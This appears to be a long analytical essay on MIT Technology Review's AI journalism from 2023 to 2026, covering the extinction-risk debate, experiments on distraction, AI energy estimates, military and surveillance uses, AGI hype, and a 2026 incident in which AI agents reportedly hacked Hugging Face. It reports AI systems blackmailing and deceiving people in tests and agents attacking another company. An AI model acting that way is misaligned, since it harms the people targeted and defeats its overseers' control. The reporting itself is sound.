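Heikkilä's point that companies can change their policies at any time has held up well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report that found companies backing away from earlier promises. The report also found that militaries were using more commercial AI, including from companies that had once broadly prohibited military work.

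### Extinction becomes a mainstream subject

In the spring of 2023 the public argument about AI moved from bias and copyright to human survival. The Review's first major contribution was Will Douglas Heaven's feature interview with Geoffrey Hinton, published on 2 May. Hinton had helped develop the methods behind modern AI and had just resigned from Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers. Fortune (2023) quoted his central statement from the interview, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to it.

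Part of his reasoning was a comparison with the brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and by Hinton's estimate GPT-4 had at most one trillion, yet it knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that it might have a better way of learning than people do. Knowing many facts is not the same as being intelligent, and GPT-4 had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Still, Hinton's change of mind got attention because he had spent decades assuming that the brain's method was better.

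Business Insider reported that he feared "bad actors" would use AI to win wars or manipulate voters. He also feared that machines would start to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards whatever someone has asked for. More power is useful for almost any task, so a capable machine might try to get it without being told to.

At the end of May, Hinton and hundreds of others, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. They asked governments to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

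Heaven looked into the reasons for this alarm in a June feature, "How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI". *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023) reproduced the feature at length. Heaven took the basic argument from a paper co-written by Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had signed the statement. According to that argument, people might build a machine that can outsmart them, they might be unable to control it, and it might do things they do not want, possibly including killing everyone.

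Each step is only a claim that something is possible, so the argument doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Vold accepted this, writing that such an event would be unprecedented and that estimates of its timing are therefore subjective. Heaven called the scenarios "a string of what-ifs".

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a critic of the statement, went further, telling him there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. Her claim was already too strong in 2023, since researchers had documented systems pursuing goals in ways their designers had not intended. It looks weaker now. Axios quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, telling a UN conference in July 2026 that AI systems had blackmailed and deceived people in tests. This is evidence of existential risk, although misbehaviour in a test is a long way from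 extinction.

### The distraction argument

Heaven's feature also included suspicions about the companies' motives. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data and Society, thought the threat of real regulation had pushed companies to take a position. If regulators worry about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, they may leave today's products alone. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, added that fear makes good advertising because people who are afraid of a technology must think it is powerful.

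The Review's specialist newsletters took up the same argument. *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023), an issue of the Friday policy newsletter The Technocrat, reported from RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica. Timnit Gebru told the audience that talk of existential risk was "a diversion tactic" by the people who had put billions into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked "Whose extinction?" because AI was already hurting marginalised people. Ryan-Mosley listed misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy as well-documented harms.

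*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the debate, lists ways companies might benefit from talk of extinction. Such talk could make their products look sophisticated, attract investors and put executives at the centre of discussions about regulation. It could also let companies call for strict rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell.

All of this is plausible, but it combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. A company can benefit from a true warning, as firms that sell smoke alarms do. The motive also doesn't fit many of the people involved. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak, and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent signatory, was a university professor.

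The large companies also disagreed with one another. Meta's AI leaders called the fears "ridiculous", according to a piece from the Review that OODA Loop excerpted, probably Heikkilä's edition for that week. If frightening people really was good for business, Meta had as much to gain from it as its rivals did.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused it by impressing investors, and the faster development they paid for alarmed people. Even if the talk had brought in money, the paper argues, more investment would not necessarily mean less attention to present harms, because a boom can just as easily put a company's faults in the news.

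Safety researchers also replied that nobody has to choose between caring about AI's current problems and caring about extinction. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in response to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He asked why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time that August, the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction.

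The two camps' concerns are compatible, and they want some of the same things. A rule that made companies test a model before release and let outsiders inspect it would help catch both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous future system. But the camps would spend a limited research budget differently, and a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose its subject.

### What the experiments found

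*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

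Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later studies also asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

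The extinction headlines worked, in that they raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
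|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing many hypotheses. Only the first result is below that threshold, and it goes against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

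The best evidence for distraction is the drop in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That result alone could reasonably have caused worry, but the third study, which was larger, repeated the measure and found no drop. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence about members of the public who read a few headlines, but it doesn't cover people who read such headlines every week for years. Participants could also give high scores to both kinds of risk, while an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it.

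Burrell's and Gebru's suspicions were mainly about regulators. Bender and Alex Hanna made the same accusation in Scientific American, writing that corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A survey of the public can't test that accusation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but regards the questions about funding, expertise and the political agenda as open. To answer them, someone would have to count what legislatures debated, funders paid for and newspapers printed before and after the spring of 2023, then separate the effect of extinction talk from that of ChatGPT, which had arrived only months earlier.

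The AI Act shows how hard that would be. Lawmakers added duties for the most powerful models in 2023, at the height of the extinction debate, and kept the rules on high-risk uses in the same law. In 2026 they postponed the high-risk rules but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. The missing technical standards and the pressure to make compliance easier for business have nothing to do with extinction, and they explain the delay at least as well as the distraction a critic could blame.

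## James O'Donnell and Will Douglas Heaven, 2024 to 2026: energy, defence, hype and loss of control

O'Donnell's best-known work for the Review is "We did the math on AI's energy footprint", a feature on AI's electricity use that he wrote with the climate reporter Casey Crownhart, published on 20 May 2025. They first set out to find how much energy a model needs to answer a single prompt.

### The energy investigation

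O'Donnell and Crownhart spoke to two dozen experts and read hundreds of pages of data and reports, according to Futurism's *High Voltage*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused to share useful numbers, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog, so the reporters used open models, which anyone can download and run.

A researcher can run an open model on a known chip, send it prompts and measure the electricity the chip draws. A data centre also uses electricity for other equipment and cooling, so O'Donnell and Crownhart doubled the chip's figure to estimate the total roughly. Nobody had estimated the chip's share of the total for image generators, and the reporters kept the same factor on experts' advice.

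None of this works for a closed model such as GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI did not disclose how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its answers) the model had, or which data centres handled which requests. According to the feature, readers should not treat the results for open models as a stand-in for ChatGPT.

The feature gave its results in joules. Electricity bills use watt-hours, each equal to 3,600 joules. The largest text model in the test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, used 3,353 joules per response at the chip and 6,706 after doubling. The doubled figure equals 1.86 watt-hours, enough to run a microwave for about eight seconds.

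Two of the three companies published their own figures that summer. In June, Sam Altman wrote in an essay that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, and in August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours.

| Task | Joules | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Llama 3.1 8B (small model) | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text, Llama 3.1 405B (large model) | 6,706 | 1.86 |
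| Standard image, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2,282 | 0.63 |
| The same, higher quality | 4,402 | 1.22 |
| Five-second video, CogVideoX | 3,400,000 | 944 |
| Average ChatGPT query, according to OpenAI | 1,224 | 0.34 |
| Median Gemini text prompt, according to Google | 864 | 0.24 |

Both companies' figures fall between those for the small and large Llama models, so the feature's range for text was sound, but it was wide. The large model used nearly 60 times as much energy as the small one. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* had already given the best single estimate, 0.3 watt-hours, in February 2025. O'Donnell and Crownhart quoted that number and added that, according to their experts, the true figure was if anything higher. If Altman's figure is right, it was about a seventh higher.

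O'Donnell has said that the story "sparked disclosures". The timing is consistent with this, since companies that had refused to answer in the spring gave numbers within about three months of publication. The feature probably added to the pressure, but Epoch AI and others were already publishing estimates, and Sasha Luccioni, who had created a system for rating models' energy efficiency, was publicly pressing companies for real data. The disclosures were limited, as Altman gave no method and Google's number covered only text. Neither figure helps to check the feature's most startling result, which was for video and came from one open model.

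### One person's share

In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley praised the new data but objected to how the feature presented it. He mainly criticised its example of an imaginary charity runner who asks a chatbot 15 questions, makes ten images for a flyer and tries three times to make a five-second video. According to the feature, this would use 2.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a microwave for over three and a half hours.

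The arithmetic is correct, but the three videos account for 98% of the total. The questions use about 28 watt-hours and the images about 12, together enough to run the microwave for around three minutes. A reader could easily conclude that asking a chatbot for advice uses a lot of energy, when by the feature's own numbers it uses little. One more sentence giving the breakdown would have prevented this, and O'Donnell and Crownhart must have had the figures. They did write later in the piece that average users were not responsible for most of the demand.

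Masley also disputed the reporters' statement that, without more disclosure from the companies, there was "little to go on at all". He assumed that OpenAI and Microsoft had 800,000 top-end chips, each drawing 700 watts and answering ChatGPT prompts around the clock. At a billion prompts a day, he calculated a maximum of 13.4 watt-hours per prompt. That leaves out cooling and other equipment, which the Review accounted for by doubling the chips' energy use, so the ceiling should be about 27 watt-hours. This is roughly 80 times the figure Altman later gave, so although the calculation rules out the most extreme fears, it is a poor substitute for disclosure.

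The average American household uses over 28,000 watt-hours of electricity a day, according to Epoch AI, and one person's 15 ChatGPT queries at 0.3 watt-hours each would add less than 0.02% to that. The Review itself published a version of this objection on the same day as the feature and in the same series. Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan (2025) argued in *AI’s Energy Impact Is Still Small* that how people handle AI's growth matters more than its impact so far. Strubell had co-written the 2019 paper with the mistaken carbon estimate that Hao later repeated.

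O'Donnell and Crownhart were more interested in total energy use. By their calculation, a billion ChatGPT messages a day would use 109 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as 10,400 American homes. That is modest for a product with so many users, but it leaves out video, the training of new models and every other company. The feature also reported that data centres' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average. Willison concluded that most single prompts use very little energy but that the total is still substantial. He faulted the reporters for lumping different kinds of AI together. They blamed AI for a doubling of data centres' electricity use between 2017 and 2023, though ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

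The feature's stated purpose was to inform decisions about where data centres go and what powers them, and it appeared before the public argument over those questions. In October 2026 the Review published an article about Americans' dislike of AI, which MIT Technology Review Japan translated. It cited a Pew survey in which more adults thought AI was bad for society than good. It also reported that 71% of people opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Half of adults were still using chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023.

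### War and surveillance

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". By that December, it had a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to help defend American forces against drones. O'Donnell wrote in a Review article that the partnership completed OpenAI's military pivot, while OpenAI presented the work as defensive. In March 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, he wrote an edition about where OpenAI's technology could be used there. The edition discussed possible uses and is not evidence that the military had used the technology in any particular strike.

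The same month, O'Donnell reported for the Review that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a secure data centre approved for classified projects. The military already used commercial models. The United States reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its attack on Iran, even after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

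Training on secret reports was the new step. When a model reads a secret report to answer a question, the report stays outside the model, and an administrator can control who sees it. Training on the report changes the model's parameters, and the model may later reproduce parts of the report for somebody without the right clearance. Heikkilä had shown the civilian version of this problem in 2022, when GPT-3 produced true details about her editor's family. The benefit is that a model trained on past operations could give more accurate answers about similar situations. The public evidence for the plan was the Review's own reporting, and Engadget introduced its comments on the plan with "if true".

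In a December 2025 story, O'Donnell reported that Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to prisons and jails, had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was testing AI tools that searched inmates' conversations for signs of planned crimes. His source was Kevin Elder, the company's president. Prisons and jails have long recorded inmates' calls, but using the recordings to build a product was new. Inmates know that somebody may be listening, but they can't switch to another phone company, so their consent doesn't mean much.

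Securus said its monitoring had helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but it did not give O'Donnell any case that the new models had uncovered. Such cases matter because planned crimes presumably come up in few of the millions of calls. If one call in 10,000 concerned a crime and the model judged 99% of calls correctly, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. Each false alarm could lead to an investigation of someone who had done nothing wrong.

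### AGI as a conspiracy theory

O'Donnell mostly wrote about what AI companies and their customers were doing, while Heaven was more interested in what people in the industry believed. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, a feature dated 30 October 2025, Heaven (2025) traced AGI from a fringe idea to the industry's main story about itself. Conferences and influential people had spread it, along with predictions of paradise and disaster.

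Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory mainly because of how believers respond to evidence. AGI has no precise definition, so nobody can prove that it isn't coming, and when a predicted date passes, believers choose another. He also saw a search for hidden truths and a wish for transcendence that reminded him of religion. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, said in the essay that computers and the internet already existed when people called them the future, while "AGI doesn't exist".

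Vallor's remark is true of any technology that hasn't been built yet. Heaven's point about definitions is stronger, since a company can raise money on a promise too vague to break. But people can still test some predictions about a vaguely defined technology, such as whether a machine will do a certain job by a certain year. Heaven went further and called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", a claim that looks less plausible now than when he made it.

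The month the essay appeared, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Although Heaven could still say that AGI had not arrived, because an agent that fails most of the projects can't "do it all", he could no longer reasonably say that the idea had no connection to reality.

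### Hype Correction

In December 2025 the Review's AI reporters published Hype Correction. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the magazine said it had coined the name for "the resetting of expectations around this technology". It cited promises that AI would solve climate change, reach human-level intelligence and free people from work, and mentioned "rumblings of a possible bubble".

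One article in the package argued that AI might not take lawyers' jobs any time soon. A year later this looks right. In December 2026, Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, a list that did not include law. A model can get much better at legal work without putting lawyers out of work, because someone still has to advise the client and answer for mistakes.

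The worry about a bubble has so far looked less justified. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. High revenue doesn't guarantee profit, and investors can overpay for a fast-growing company, so a crash is still possible even with strong demand.

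Todd also checked forecasts of AI ability. He was more optimistic than most, and he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. His results support the Review on one point, because company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But the leaders' forecasts were closer than those of the public and the superforecasters, who had expected far too little. A reader in December 2025 would have done far better to discount the industry's claims a little than to dismiss them.

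The Review also gave space to people who thought its reporters were worrying about the wrong thing. Garrison Lovely's "The AI doomers feel undeterred" ran as part of Hype Correction. In the opening, which he reproduces in his Obsolete post *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Lovely notes that many so-called doomers would rather be known as AI safety advocates. They argue that without more regulation, the industry could rush towards systems it can't control.

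A disappointing product launch does little to answer them. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, has argued that the danger deserves attention even if it isn't close, just as people would start thinking about a large asteroid well before 2066 if astronomers found it was due to hit the Earth in 2067.

### The Hugging Face incident

The argument about control became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents with their own models. In his edition of 27 July, Heaven took the alarm seriously but blamed human hubris rather than a rogue AI.

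In September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why his announcement had spread so widely when so many earlier warnings had not. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for slower development of large language models, listing cyberattacks, bioterrorism and severe economic damage among the dangers.

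Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei. Heaven's piece of 14 September, probably an edition of The Algorithm, began by noting how unlikely this agreement was. Musk and Altman had been attacking each other in court only months before, in a lawsuit that Musk lost. In the introduction to its translation, MIT Technology Review Japan says Heaven's inquiry into the hack pointed to a defective model whose training had failed, rather than one that had become too clever. It also asks whether the companies wanted to reduce the risk or deal with their own urgent problems.

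The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause would give each company time to fix its internal problems, and it would suit the leaders to stop while they were ahead. But the sudden agreement could also be sincere. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so one that feared the technology would want all of them to slow down together. More transparency, which seems to be Heaven's remedy, would be useful in either case, because outsiders could then check what had gone wrong.

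His diagnosis of the hack is less reassuring than it sounds. Safety researchers worry mainly that training will produce a system that does things its makers did not intend, even if the system is neither brilliant nor malicious. A model that attacks another company because its training failed is an example. Blaming human hubris settles who is responsible but doesn't make the next accident less likely, especially if the next model is more capable.

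### Gebru, Bender and the mathematics

On 22 September the Review published an opinion article, "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whose paper had led to Gebru's exit from Google. They argued that the companies had spent the summer advertising their products and that journalists had repeated the claims. According to the introduction to MIT Technology Review Japan's translation, experts who looked closely found that the hacking was a failure of security and that the companies' mathematical results were less novel than they had seemed.

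Gebru and Bender's best point is that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from the maker to its product. OpenAI built the agents, gave them access to computers and decided how closely to watch them. A court or regulator should be able to hold the company responsible without first deciding whether a model can go rogue.

Five days earlier, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, had attacked the industry's pessimists along with its salespeople. They called the two groups "two sides of the same coin", since both believe that AI will inevitably become powerful and autonomous. The two groups do share this belief, but they could share it because it is true.

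The mathematics is the easiest part of this to test. Doubts about novelty were reasonable, because in October 2025 OpenAI staff had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found already published solutions. Gebru and Bender may also have been right about the results of summer 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check each step of a proof, certified it the next day. On 23 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. No model could have copied these proofs from the literature,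 because nobody had found them before.

These proofs don't make the summer's results more original, but they refute the broader suggestion that AI's mathematical breakthroughs are mostly marketing. A narrower complaint about credit still holds. In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and the other members of an outside committee accepted the proof in November but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

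At an event in September, subscribers asked more questions than the Review's AI staff could answer in 30 minutes. Written replies followed, which MIT Technology Review Japan translated. The headline question was whether AI could really kill everyone. Heaven had called that possibility "a string of what-ifs" three years earlier.
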